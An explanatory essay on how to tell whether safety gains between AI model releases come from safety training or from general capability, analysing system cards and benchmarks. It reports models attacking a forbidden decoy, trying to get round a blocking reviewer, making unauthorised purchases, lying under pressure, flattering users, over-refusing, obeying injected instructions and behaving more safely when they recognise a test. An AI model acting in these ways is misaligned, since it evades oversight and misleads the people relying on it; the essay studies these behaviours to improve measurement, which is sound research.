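# Attributing safety gains between AI model releases to safety training or to general capability

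## Why a better safety score can have several causes

AI developers test each new model for safety before release and usually compare its results with those of the model it replaces. The newer model often does better, but it has usually had more safety training and is also more capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes raised the score, or whether the gain needed both. Attributing a safety gain means working out how much of it came from safety work and how much would have come anyway from building a stronger model. This matters when a developer is deciding whether to cut back its safety programme. The programme may be adding little if capability brings most of the gain, but if the programme brings it, the next model could lose the gain after the cut.

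OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides a typical example. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) OpenAI tested Astra and three older models in realistic office software for email, web browsing, project management and sales. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated and many files and records were similar, so a careless model could easily leak data or make an unauthorised purchase. Every task could still be completed safely. The misaligned outcome rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model used as the main comparison, and 3.4% for Astra. The rate for unauthorised transactions alone fell from 38.0% to 6.8%.

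OpenAI names several plausible causes. It trained Astra to take care over consequential actions, and it describes changes made at many points in training to improve alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends). It also calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed. The comparison doesn't include a version of Astra without the new safety work, or a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with it, so it doesn't show how far the rate would have fallen without that work.

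OpenAI ran the test again after giving the models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. Sol's rate dropped to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. The instructions alone, with no retraining, removed 10.8 of the 15.4 percentage points that had separated Sol from Astra. Sol was evidently able to behave much more carefully once it was told what care required, which narrows the possible explanations a little. It is still unclear from these figures whether Astra needed less instruction because OpenAI had trained it to be cautious or because a stronger model is better at working out unstated rules.

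### What changes between two releases

A release is a version of a model that a developer makes available. It is trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model acquires much of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents and code. Post-training is the training that follows, which includes showing the model examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that went well.

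The split between pretraining and post-training does not separate Astra's capability gains from its safety gains. OpenAI reports alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning. It also uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason, which makes them better at mathematics and programming as well as at following rules. It is more useful to distinguish methods by their purpose. A safety method is a change to data or training, at any stage, that a developer makes in order to improve safe behaviour. Examples include penalising a model for cheating on its tasks and adversarial training, where an automated attacker writes malicious instructions and the model learns to resist them. The safety recipe is the whole set of safety methods in one release.

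General capability is the ability that shows up across many tests of knowledge, reasoning and task completion. Models that do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, so it is reasonable to summarise a model's results in one number, its capability score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated this score from 12 tests, ranging from school mathematics to medical questions. They put the results of every test on a common scale and found the weighted combination that varied most between models. For the chat models in their study, this combination captured 70.8% of the variation in results.

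A safety score is a model's result on a safety test, expressed so that higher means safer. On the office test without the written policy, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 81.2 and Astra scores 96.6. The word "safety" describes the test's purpose, and several quite different changes in a model can raise or lower its score.

### Routes to a higher score

The most direct cause is a change in behavior, where safety training leads a model to decline harmful requests that it was able to carry out before. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that followed Astra later the same month, comes fairly close to isolating this effect. OpenAI found no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in its cybersecurity capability, but gave it the same types of data and training as Astra. Both Sol models were then tested on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol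 resisted 5.8% of them and GPT-6 Sol resisted 85.8%. The choice of prompts explains part of the gap, because OpenAI had told the attacking models to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were to be expected. Even so, it is hard to see what besides the new training could account for most of an 80-point difference between two models of roughly similar capability.

Capability can also raise a safety score without new safety training, because following a rule takes understanding. A model that confuses two similarly named customer files may send confidential data to the wrong person, even if it is as cautious as a model that tells them apart. Ren and colleagues argue more generally that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm if used maliciously. Understanding a risk does not always prevent harm, however. *V3AST-Bench*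 (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that write and run code on their own, and found that they could explicitly recognise a risk and still cause the harm.

A safety score also depends on whether the model can finish the task, so greater capability often lowers the score. Suppose an agent has to install a software package that secretly steals passwords. An agent too weak to get the installation working leaks nothing and looks safe. To distinguish incompetence from caution, Feng and colleagues paired each of their 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin that requires the same skills, and scored safety only on risky tasks whose twin the agent had passed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the twins and still caused verified harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. If a new release can complete many more tasks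 than the old one, it has more chances to do damage, so safety training that only kept the score level would have prevented some harm even though the two scores show no improvement.

Competence can also work in the opposite direction, since a model that can do the job honestly has less reason to cheat. But this can explain very little of one of Astra's most striking results. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises, each with a hidden string of text to capture, and planted a second copy of the string in nearby infrastructure that the models were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of cases, and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases, and in nearly all the rest it failed and still left the decoy alone.

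A stronger model may also behave better because it is quicker to suspect that it is being tested. On simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic thinks the same tendency in its newest models makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

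Finally, capability can make safety training itself work better. Developers cannot show a model every situation it will meet, so they train it on examples and hope that it learns the principle. A more capable model may learn more from the same examples. Capability and safety training would then interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Results from the GPT-6 family suggest such an interaction. Astra, Sol and the smaller Luna all had the same types of data and training, and they resisted 97.3%, 85.8% and 73.8% of high-risk biology jailbreaks respectively. The training seems to have achieved more in the larger models. The same order holds in four of the five categories that OpenAI tested. In the fifth, cybersecurity, Luna beat Sol by 87.5% to 79.8%, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a habit of refusing too much,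 including legitimate requests. The three models may also have received different amounts of training, even though the types were the same.

### Why releases do not separate the causes

These causes are harder to tell apart because commercial developers rarely change one thing at a time. A developer wants to ship the best model it can, so it includes every capability improvement and safety method that is ready by the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published alongside the Astra card, presents Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model, as more robust thanks to new training techniques, and as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports both a "major step up" in performance and the best results of any model so far on the company's automated alignment test.

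Safety scores tend to rise with capability, but some fall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and about influence operations. Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests least often of the models that Anthropic tested as agents on security tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's card for the models that followed Astra, notes that they scored about the same as Astra on most alignment tests, but that OpenAI found them less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusals in response. Greater capability could still have raised the scores that fell, if the developer also loosened its safety training, perhaps to reduce needless refusals, and this lowered them by more.

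The test may also change. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had just blocked one of its actions. The rate was 5% at first, and 7.3% for the same model some weeks later, when OpenAI ran a slightly updated version of the test. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. Anyone who compares the old model's score in the old card with the new model's score in the new card may therefore be measuring a change in the test. The office comparison is safer in this respect because both models' scores are in the same card.

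### Three questions that sound alike

The question of whether safety training or capability "explains" better scores can mean any of three things, and evidence that is useful for answering it in one sense can be useless in another.

To find out what predicts safety scores across models, a researcher collects many models, records how capable each one is and how its developer trained it for safety, and checks how closely each factor tracks the scores. Ren and colleagues did this for capability. The result describes the models that happen to exist, and a factor can predict their scores well or badly regardless of how much it affects them. If the richest developers build the strongest models and also spend the most on safety, capability would predict safety scores well even if it contributed nothing to them. If every developer used identical safety training, that training would predict none of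 the differences in scores, yet dropping it might sharply lower them all.

*What would the new model have scored with the old safety recipe?* This question is about a single model that combines the new model's capability with the old recipe. Usually nobody has trained that model or published its results, which makes it a missing model. For the office test, the missing model would be as capable as Astra and have the safety recipe of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can train it and measure its score. Everyone else has to look for a similar published model or make assumptions about how the missing one would have behaved.

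Even full knowledge of the missing models would not determine how much credit each cause deserves. If a capability gain adds a lot under the old recipe and little under the new one, its contribution has no single size, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing the total. One rule from game theory, the Shapley value, gives each cause its average contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Other rules can give different answers from the same scores.

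### Four invented models

A small example makes it possible to compare the methods on the same numbers. The models and their scores are invented. A developer has an old release and a new one, and the new one has both greater general capability and a new safety recipe. With two levels of capability and two recipes, four models are possible:

| | Old safety recipe | New safety recipe |
|---|---|---|
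| **Old capability** | 60 | 90 |
| **New capability** | 80 | 95 |

All four scores come from the same safety test, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. For simplicity, the scores contain no random error, and changing the recipe doesn't affect capability. In practice, a safety method can make a model slightly better or worse at other work.

The public sees only the old release, which scored 60, and the new release, which scored 95, but not the missing models, which scored 80 and 90. An outsider can calculate from the published scores that the gain was 35 points, but can't tell what caused it. The published scores would be the same if the stronger model with the old recipe had scored 60 and the weaker model with the new recipe had scored 95, in which case greater capability alone would not have raised the score. They would also be the same if those two hidden scores were swapped,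 but then the new recipe alone would have made no difference.

The developer could fill in the table by training the two missing models, but how much training this takes depends on what the recipe contains. If the safety methods all belong to post-training, the developer can run the other recipe on each pretrained model. If some of them alter the pretraining data, as in Astra's case, it has to pretrain both models again.

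## What a safety score measures besides safety

A developer that cannot afford to train the missing models can still check what its safety test measures. Many tests award a point only when a model finishes a task without causing harm, so the score can rise because the model finishes more tasks, behaves more safely while doing them, or both. Some researchers record ability and conduct separately to see which changed before asking why.

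### Planning ability and danger avoidance

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested how safely 23 language models plan actions for robots. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but keeps it within the child's reach, whereas shutting it in a drawer achieves the goal safely. The task description mentions the child, but the model has to infer the danger. The benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 such tasks, and the main results come from 1,044 of the harder ones. Software checks every plan against fixed rules, so the verdicts don't depend on a human or AI judge.

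The researchers report three rates for each model. Feasibility (F) is the share of its plans that reach the goal, whether or not they are dangerous. The safety rate (S) is the share that reach the goal without triggering any danger. A low S is ambiguous, because a model that cannot plan scores as badly as one that plans well and ignores the child. Safety intention (SI) is meant to distinguish these cases. The software reruns each plan, and whenever an action is impossible in the current situation, it changes the situation so that the action can go ahead. It skips any action that doesn't exist in the task. A plan that triggers no danger in this rerun counts towards SI, even if it would never have worked.

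Across the 23 models, S is close to the product of the other two rates:

S ≈ F × SI

If half of a model's plans work and half avoid danger, about a quarter should do both. The share would be exactly a quarter if the model were equally likely to avoid danger whether or not its plan worked. When Zhang and colleagues regressed S on the product of these two rates, they got an R² of 0.99, which means the product accounts for 99% of the variation in S between models. This fit is less impressive given that feasibility ranges from 0.4% to 99.6% and a model that can hardly plan must have an S near zero. A regression on feasibility alone, using the published results for each model, gives an R² of about 0.90.

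Four of the models show how the product behaves across the range (all figures are percentages):

| Model | F | SI | F × SI | Measured S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5 | 41.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5 | 52.0 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5 high | 99.5 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

The product is nearly exact for the two strong planners but almost six points too high for Llama-3.1-405B. Only 41.2% of that model's working plans were safe, although 52.0% of all its plans avoided danger. This may be partly because the tasks that are easiest for it to plan have the least visible dangers. It produced working plans for 66.2% of tasks involving privacy or social norms and 47.9% of tasks involving physical hazards, but a smaller share of the working plans were safe in the first group. An exact version of the formula is S = F × SP,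 where SP (safety precision) is the share of working plans that are safe. It is exact by definition but less useful for weak planners, whose SP is calculated from very few plans.

### How much of the gain comes from ability

Among the 18 open-source models, which range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ability improves much more with size than safe behavior does. For each tenfold increase in parameters, F rises by 26.8 percentage points, SI by 4.5 and S by 12.0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on S mainly because more of their plans can be carried out.

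Taking logarithms turns the product F × SI into a sum, so each factor's share of the growth can be expressed as a percentage. From Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-405B, F rises from 0.5% to 52.5%, a factor of 105, whose natural logarithm is 4.65. SI rises from 41.4% to 52.0%, a factor of 1.26, whose natural logarithm is 0.23. Ability therefore accounts for 4.65 of the total 4.88, or about 95%.

This figure depends heavily on the starting point. The small model's 0.5% is about five working plans out of 1,044, and as the first value of F approaches zero, ability's share approaches 100%, regardless of how SI changes. If the small model had started at 20% with the same SI, the share would have been 81%. The method also cannot be applied to the measured safety rate, because Llama-3.2-3B's S was zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

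The comparison between the same two models looks different in percentage points. The product rises by 27.1 points. Better planning alone, with SI still at 41.4%, would have added 21.5 of them. Safer conduct alone would have added almost nothing, since only one plan in 200 worked. The remaining 5.5 points are an interaction that appears only when both improve, and the data provide no basis for assigning them to either planning or conduct.

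The slopes give a more reliable estimate because they use all 18 models. These models average about 29% on F and about 49% on SI. Around those values, a tenfold increase in size should add roughly 13 points to the product through planning and a little over one point through safer conduct. The sum is somewhat more than the 12 points S actually gained, but ability clearly accounts for most of the gain in this estimate too.

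That conclusion applies to open models across a huge range of sizes, but not to comparisons between two strong releases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking and GPT-5 high both plan almost perfectly, yet their safety rates are 25 points apart, and nearly all of the difference is in SI. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had the highest feasibility but still produced dangerous plans on about 28% of tasks. When models plan this well, further gains in S have to come from avoiding danger.

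Three proprietary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, score well above the rest on SI: GPT-5 high at 81.4%, Gemini-2.5-Pro at 73.7% and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview at 71.6%. The open-source models, including those that reason, score between 38% and 57%, as do the proprietary models Claude-Sonnet-4.5 and GPT-5.1 when run without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues think that training methods matter more than size here, but they can't identify which methods. OpenAI describes the same approach to safety training for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, whose SI scores differ by 27 points, and none of the developers reports training its model specifically for safe robot planning. With only three models in the upper group, it is hard to conclude more than that size alone doesn't explain the gap.

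### What is left in the conduct measure

SI depends on how much a model prioritizes safety, but also on whether it notices danger, which is partly a matter of ability. The researchers tested this by adding up to 64 irrelevant actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its SI fell by 24.4 points. The added actions presumably made the relevant details easier to miss, rather than making the model less willing to protect people.

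SI may also overrate weak models. Because the software skips actions that don't exist, a model that gets the name of a dangerous action wrong will seem to have avoided it. Zhang and colleagues found no conflict between SI and the actual outcome in 110,001 combinations of model and task, but the comparison is informative only where the plan worked. For the other plans, the main evidence that SI is accurate is a hand check of 50 plans, in which the human verdicts matched SI every time. If SI is still too high for the smallest models, conduct improves by more than 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in model size, and the 95% figure overstates the contribution of ability.

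Splitting a score into ability and conduct also doesn't show how much of the gain came from safety training. In the invented example, suppose the old release completes 95 of 100 tasks, 60 of them safely, and the new release completes all 100, 95 of them safely. The safe share of completed tasks rises from 63% to 95%, and the logarithmic method attributes 11% of the gain to ability and 89% to conduct. The new safety recipe doesn't account for all of that 89%. The stronger model scores 80 with the old recipe, so greater capability alone raises the safe share from 63% to 80%. Much of the improvement in conduct could have come without new safety work, perhaps because a stronger model notices more dangers.

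### Accuracy inside calibration and honesty scores

Some safety scores contain an ability measure that isn't obvious from their names. The Brier score, for example, is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. To calculate it, a tester takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it and averages over all the questions. Lower is better. *Safetywashing*, the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, splits this average into two terms. For the answers given with confidence c, of which a proportion p are right, the split is:

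(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence and accuracy match. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the answers at a given confidence level become more uniformly right or more uniformly wrong, whatever that level is.

Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, so none of its Brier score of 0.24 comes from miscalibration. A stronger model is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain. It is overconfident, which adds 0.01 to its Brier score, but its total is only 0.10, and lower scores are better. A developer that replaced the first model with the second could report a large improvement in its calibration score even though calibration had become worse.

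Ren and colleagues found that this confusion is severe. Among chat models answering questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the correlation between accuracy and the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better) was 95.5%. The correlation between accuracy and the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the first term averaged over all levels of confidence, was 20.1%. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes. For comparing releases of different capability, the calibration error alone is better.

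Honesty tests can have the same problem, since a model that knows more facts will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoid this by scoring honesty separately from accuracy. In each of 1,500 examples, they first put the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further questions if the answer is a simple yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they take that answer to be the model's belief. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an error, so a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest.

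Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more under pressure. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with the amount of computing used in training was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. (A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 100% if they match exactly and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.)

The scoring rule probably accounts for some of the fall in honesty. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and the researchers don't count a lie when a model dodges the question or has no consistent belief. They also found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. A small model may therefore look honest partly because it has no settled view to contradict. If so, ability is affecting the score again, this time by lowering the stronger model's result.

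The MASK study by Ren and colleagues infers from the negative correlation that good honesty scores come from design decisions and fine-tuning more than from capability. Their experiments on individual models support this more directly. Telling Llama-2-7B to be honest raised its honesty score by 12.2%, and separately training small add-on weights to push its internal activity towards honest answers raised it by 6.6%. For the larger Llama-2-13B, the gains were 8.8% and 13.1%. The underlying model stayed the same in each comparison, so a general rise in capability is an unlikely explanation. The models are old, and the results show only that honesty can improve in this way, not how much of any later release's improvement did.

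### When failure passes for safety

Tests of resistance to attack often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do what the attacker wants. Researchers usually turn this into a safety score by taking the share of attacks that failed, as Ren and colleagues did. That share includes refusals, failed attempts to comply, and runs in which something broke before the model could refuse or try to comply.

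*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes an extreme case in ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents. ASB records each attack as successful or unsuccessful, with no third category for errors. In four runs, the software around the models rejected the format of all 400 requests, so none reached a model. ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% each time, the same score it would give if the models had resisted every attack.

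Partial failures are harder to notice. One defence in the study adds delimiters, markers intended to separate trusted instructions from other text. With this defence, the software around the model Mistral-Nemo-12B rejected between 64 and 71 of 400 cases, compared with 4 without it. The reported attack success rate was nearly the same with the defence (30.0%) as without it (30.5%). Excluding the rejected cases, attacks succeeded about 36% of the time with the defence and 31% without. This doesn't prove that the delimiters did harm, because the rejected cases may have been unusually easy or hard to resist, but it does show that the reported rate depends on both the model's behaviour and the software's reliability.

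ASB's scoring can also err in the other direction. According to *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), the agent refuses at some point in between 5% and 28% of the attacks that ASB counts as successful. ASB counts them because the agent also used a harmful tool. This is reasonable if using the tool does the damage, but less so if the aim is to measure whether the agent went along with the attack.

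A common remedy is to leave out cases in which the agent never had a real opportunity to do harm. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests agents that operate Android apps in which an attacker has planted malicious instructions, and excludes runs in which the agent is too weak to reach those instructions. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports the attack success rate for all cases and for those in which the agent completed its original task, and finds that the rate remains substantial in the second group.

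The choice of which tasks to count can reverse a safety ranking. For example, a weak agent might reach the malicious text in 20 tasks out of 100 and obey it in 10, while a strong agent reaches it in all 100 and obeys it in 30. Over all tasks, the weak agent looks safer, because the attack succeeds 10% of the time against it and 30% of the time against the strong one. Among the tasks where each agent saw the text, the strong agent looks safer, because it obeyed 30% of the time and the weak one obeyed 50% of the time. The first comparison is the right one for a company that wants to know how much damage each agent would do if deployed today. The second better measures how the agents behave when they have the chance to obey, so it is usually more relevant to whether safety training worked.

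The comparison still isn't completely fair. The 20 tasks the weak agent could do were probably the simplest, and the attacks in them may have been easier or harder to resist than those in the other tasks. Feng and colleagues test each agent on a harmless version of the task, which shows more clearly whether it had the necessary skills, but two agents may still pass different sets of harmless versions. It would be better to compare them only on tasks that both can do.

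Capability can still affect a safety score after failed runs are removed. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on 570 long tasks with simulated tools. It excluded runs that broke down for technical reasons, unless the agent had already done something unsafe. Models that followed instructions better still tended to behave more safely. Their developers may also have given them more safety training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that capability was responsible.

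The results also varied greatly by type of risk. Claude-4.5-Sonnet had an average safe rate of 95.8% against users trying to misuse it. Its rate was 5.9% when well-meaning users left important details out of their instructions, because it usually guessed instead of asking. An average over such different tests would depend heavily on how many of each the researchers included.

### Measuring capability alongside safety

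Lack of ability can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, studied how fine-tuning a model, or training it further for a particular job, affects its safety. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on harmless material such as school mathematics and science questions. After each pass through the material, they gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts and used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the replies.

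One of the training sets, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions whose answers are single letters. After fine-tuning on it, the Qwen models often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter too. Such a reply can't help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard classified many of them as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The training had mostly damaged the models' ability to reply coherently, so these figures alone overstate the damage to their safeguards.

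Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose their training settings with a specific capability goal in mind, and report how well the model meets that goal alongside the safety result. Studies of methods for preserving safety currently use different settings, often without explaining why, so it is hard to tell whether one method is better than another or just changes the model less. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring how coherent the replies are, using perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. High perplexity is a sign that the safety verdicts may be unreliable.

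Their tests of SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method meant to preserve a model's safeguards, show why both figures matter. With ordinary fine-tuning on science questions, the smallest Llama model reached 55.4% accuracy and gave harmful replies to 10.8% of the harmful prompts. The safest version with SafeLoRA reduced harmful replies to 6.0%, but accuracy also fell, to 46.3%. Comparing only the safety figures would miss the drop in accuracy and leave open whether SafeLoRA protects the safeguards in particular or limits everything the model learns from fine-tuning.

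Reporting capability alongside safety doesn't settle whether a model became safer, because the result can depend on the test. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored as safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. This evidence comes from small models, and larger ones may be less prone to incoherent replies, but measuring safety and capability on the same model makes sense at any size.

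### Test recognition

All these corrections assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. If it is more careful when it recognises a test, its score can rise without any change in its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model acts safely in 80% of cases when it doesn't recognise the test and in 100% when it does. If it recognises one test in ten, it scores 82. If a later release recognises six in ten and is otherwise the same, it scores 92, though it would be no safer in ordinary use.

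Recognising a test can raise a model's safety score by no more than the share of runs in which the model recognises it. OpenAI saw signs of suspicion in 9.6% of Astra's coding runs, so if Astra showed such signs every time it recognised the test, recognition could have added at most 9.6 points to its score. The limit could be higher if a model can recognise a test without showing it.

Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The simplest way is to read the model's written reasoning and compare the runs in which it mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't. The results are hard to interpret, because a scenario that looks artificial may also contain a more obvious danger, and the model may be behaving well for that reason. A better method is to rewrite the same scenario to look more like ordinary use and see whether the behaviour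 changes, though it is difficult to guarantee that the danger stays equally clear.

Activation steering comes closer to a controlled experiment. Researchers record the model's internal activity on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like normal use, and calculate the average difference. They then add or subtract this difference while the model answers a fixed prompt. If the model behaves worse when they subtract it, recognizing the test was probably raising its safety score. Steering can disrupt a model in unrelated ways, so a careful experiment includes a random change of the same size for comparison. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have for open models but not for Astra or Claude.

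*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applies methods of this kind in eight experiments on 37 open models. Internal signs that a model recognized an evaluation persisted when the prompts were rewritten, and steering could alter them. The study also relates this recognition to a model's family, size and type of training, so it may well differ between two releases. According to the paper, benchmark scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" on how safely a model will behave in deployment.

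The bias may not always be upward, however. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the effect of recognizing a test depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. A model that thinks a prompt is testing its capabilities is more likely to comply, which lowers its safety score if the request is harmful. The authors conclude that suppressing all signs of recognition at once is not a reliable way to correct a safety evaluation, because it removes both influences that raise the score and influences that lower it. They recommend reporting how often each kind of recognition occurs.

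Test recognition would remain a problem even if a developer trained both missing models. In the invented example, greater capability raises the score from 60 to 80 under the old recipe, but some of those 20 points could come from the stronger model spotting the test more quickly. The new recipe raises the weaker model's score from 60 to 90, and some of those 30 points could also come from recognition if the safety training used scenarios that resemble the test. The four scores and the differences between them would be correct, but part of each difference would exist only on the test. To measure that part, the developer would have to measure recognition and its effect on behaviour in all four models.

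## How closely safety scores follow general capability

Examining a single test shows how capability can raise or lower a safety score. Measuring how strong the link is in practice requires comparing many models, starting with a capability score for each.

### Building a capability score

*Safetywashing* starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability test. The raw columns aren't comparable, since scores may range from 20% to 90% on one test and from 70% to 80% on another. Ren and colleagues therefore subtract each column's average from its entries and divide the results by the column's standard deviation, which gives every column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

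They then use principal component analysis to reduce each row to one number. This technique finds a weight for each test such that the squared weights add up to 1 and the weighted total varies as much as possible between models. The resulting set of weights is the first principal component. A model's capability score is its projection on that component, meaning its standardised results (z) multiplied by the weights (w) and added up:

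capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Three invented models and two capability tests are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Capability score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.87 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0.50 | 90 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 1.37 | 80 |

Model A's standardised results are −1.22 and −1.41. With two positively correlated tests, both weights are always about 0.71, so A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.22 − 1.41), or −1.87. In this example, the first component captures 93% of the variation in the two columns.

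The last step is to calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores. If no scores are tied, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A comes last on both measures, while B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.5, which Ren and colleagues would write as 50%.

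The models' capability scores range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the average of the models in the study, so a score has meaning only relative to that group, and adding a new model changes all the others' scores slightly. The first component captures 70.8% of the variation, about what one would expect given that the average correlation between two of the 12 capability tests was 67.5%. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would capture 70.2%. The remaining 29% or so includes differences in particular skills between models of similar overall strength.

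### What *Safetywashing* found

Ren and colleagues calculated each safety test's correlation with capability across 26 chat models. The results covered almost the whole possible range:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejects common misconceptions | 81.2% |
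| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Does not produce the harmful content | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing. They count a correlation below 40% as low. About half of the safety tests they examined correlated highly with capability. The pattern was similar when they used the amount of computing in training instead of the capability score, though they could find or estimate that amount for only 21 of the 26 models.

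Part of this range comes from how broadly developers and researchers use the word "safety". MT-Bench rewards helpful, well-written answers, so we would expect stronger models to do better. WMDP is a knowledge test scored in reverse, and its strong negative correlation mostly confirms that models with more general knowledge also know more about dangerous subjects. The sycophancy result is more informative, because it wasn't obvious in advance that the stronger models in this group would be more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

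How closely truthfulness follows general capability can also depend heavily on how researchers score the same questions. On TruthfulQA, the correlation with capability was 81.2% when models chose from a list of answers and 32.8% when they wrote their own and a judge marked only whether the answers were true. A model can do well under the second rule by saying "I have no comment". When answers also had to be informative, the correlation was 72.9%.

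Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They recommend that people who create safety tests report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and try to design tests where that correlation is low. They also say developers shouldn't claim to have improved safety unless the improvement is larger than capability alone would produce. Alternatively, researchers could use any test, as long as they compared safety methods on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues doubt this would last, because similar conventions in the past were easy to ignore once a test became popular.

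### Reading a high correlation

A high correlation between a safety score and capability is good evidence that the score can rise without new safety work, but weak evidence about how much safety training contributed. For example, five models, in order of capability, might score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 without safety training. If their developers all use the same training and it adds 30 points to each score, the models score 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The correlation with capability is 100% with or without the training, so it doesn't reflect the 30 points the training added.

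Safety training can itself cause safety scores to correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues point out that a widely used method for resisting attacks might work better in stronger models, which would make resistance rise with capability. They would then direct further research elsewhere, since the problem would shrink as models improved. This is reasonable advice about choosing research topics, but developers would still need to use the method, because the improvement with capability would depend on it.

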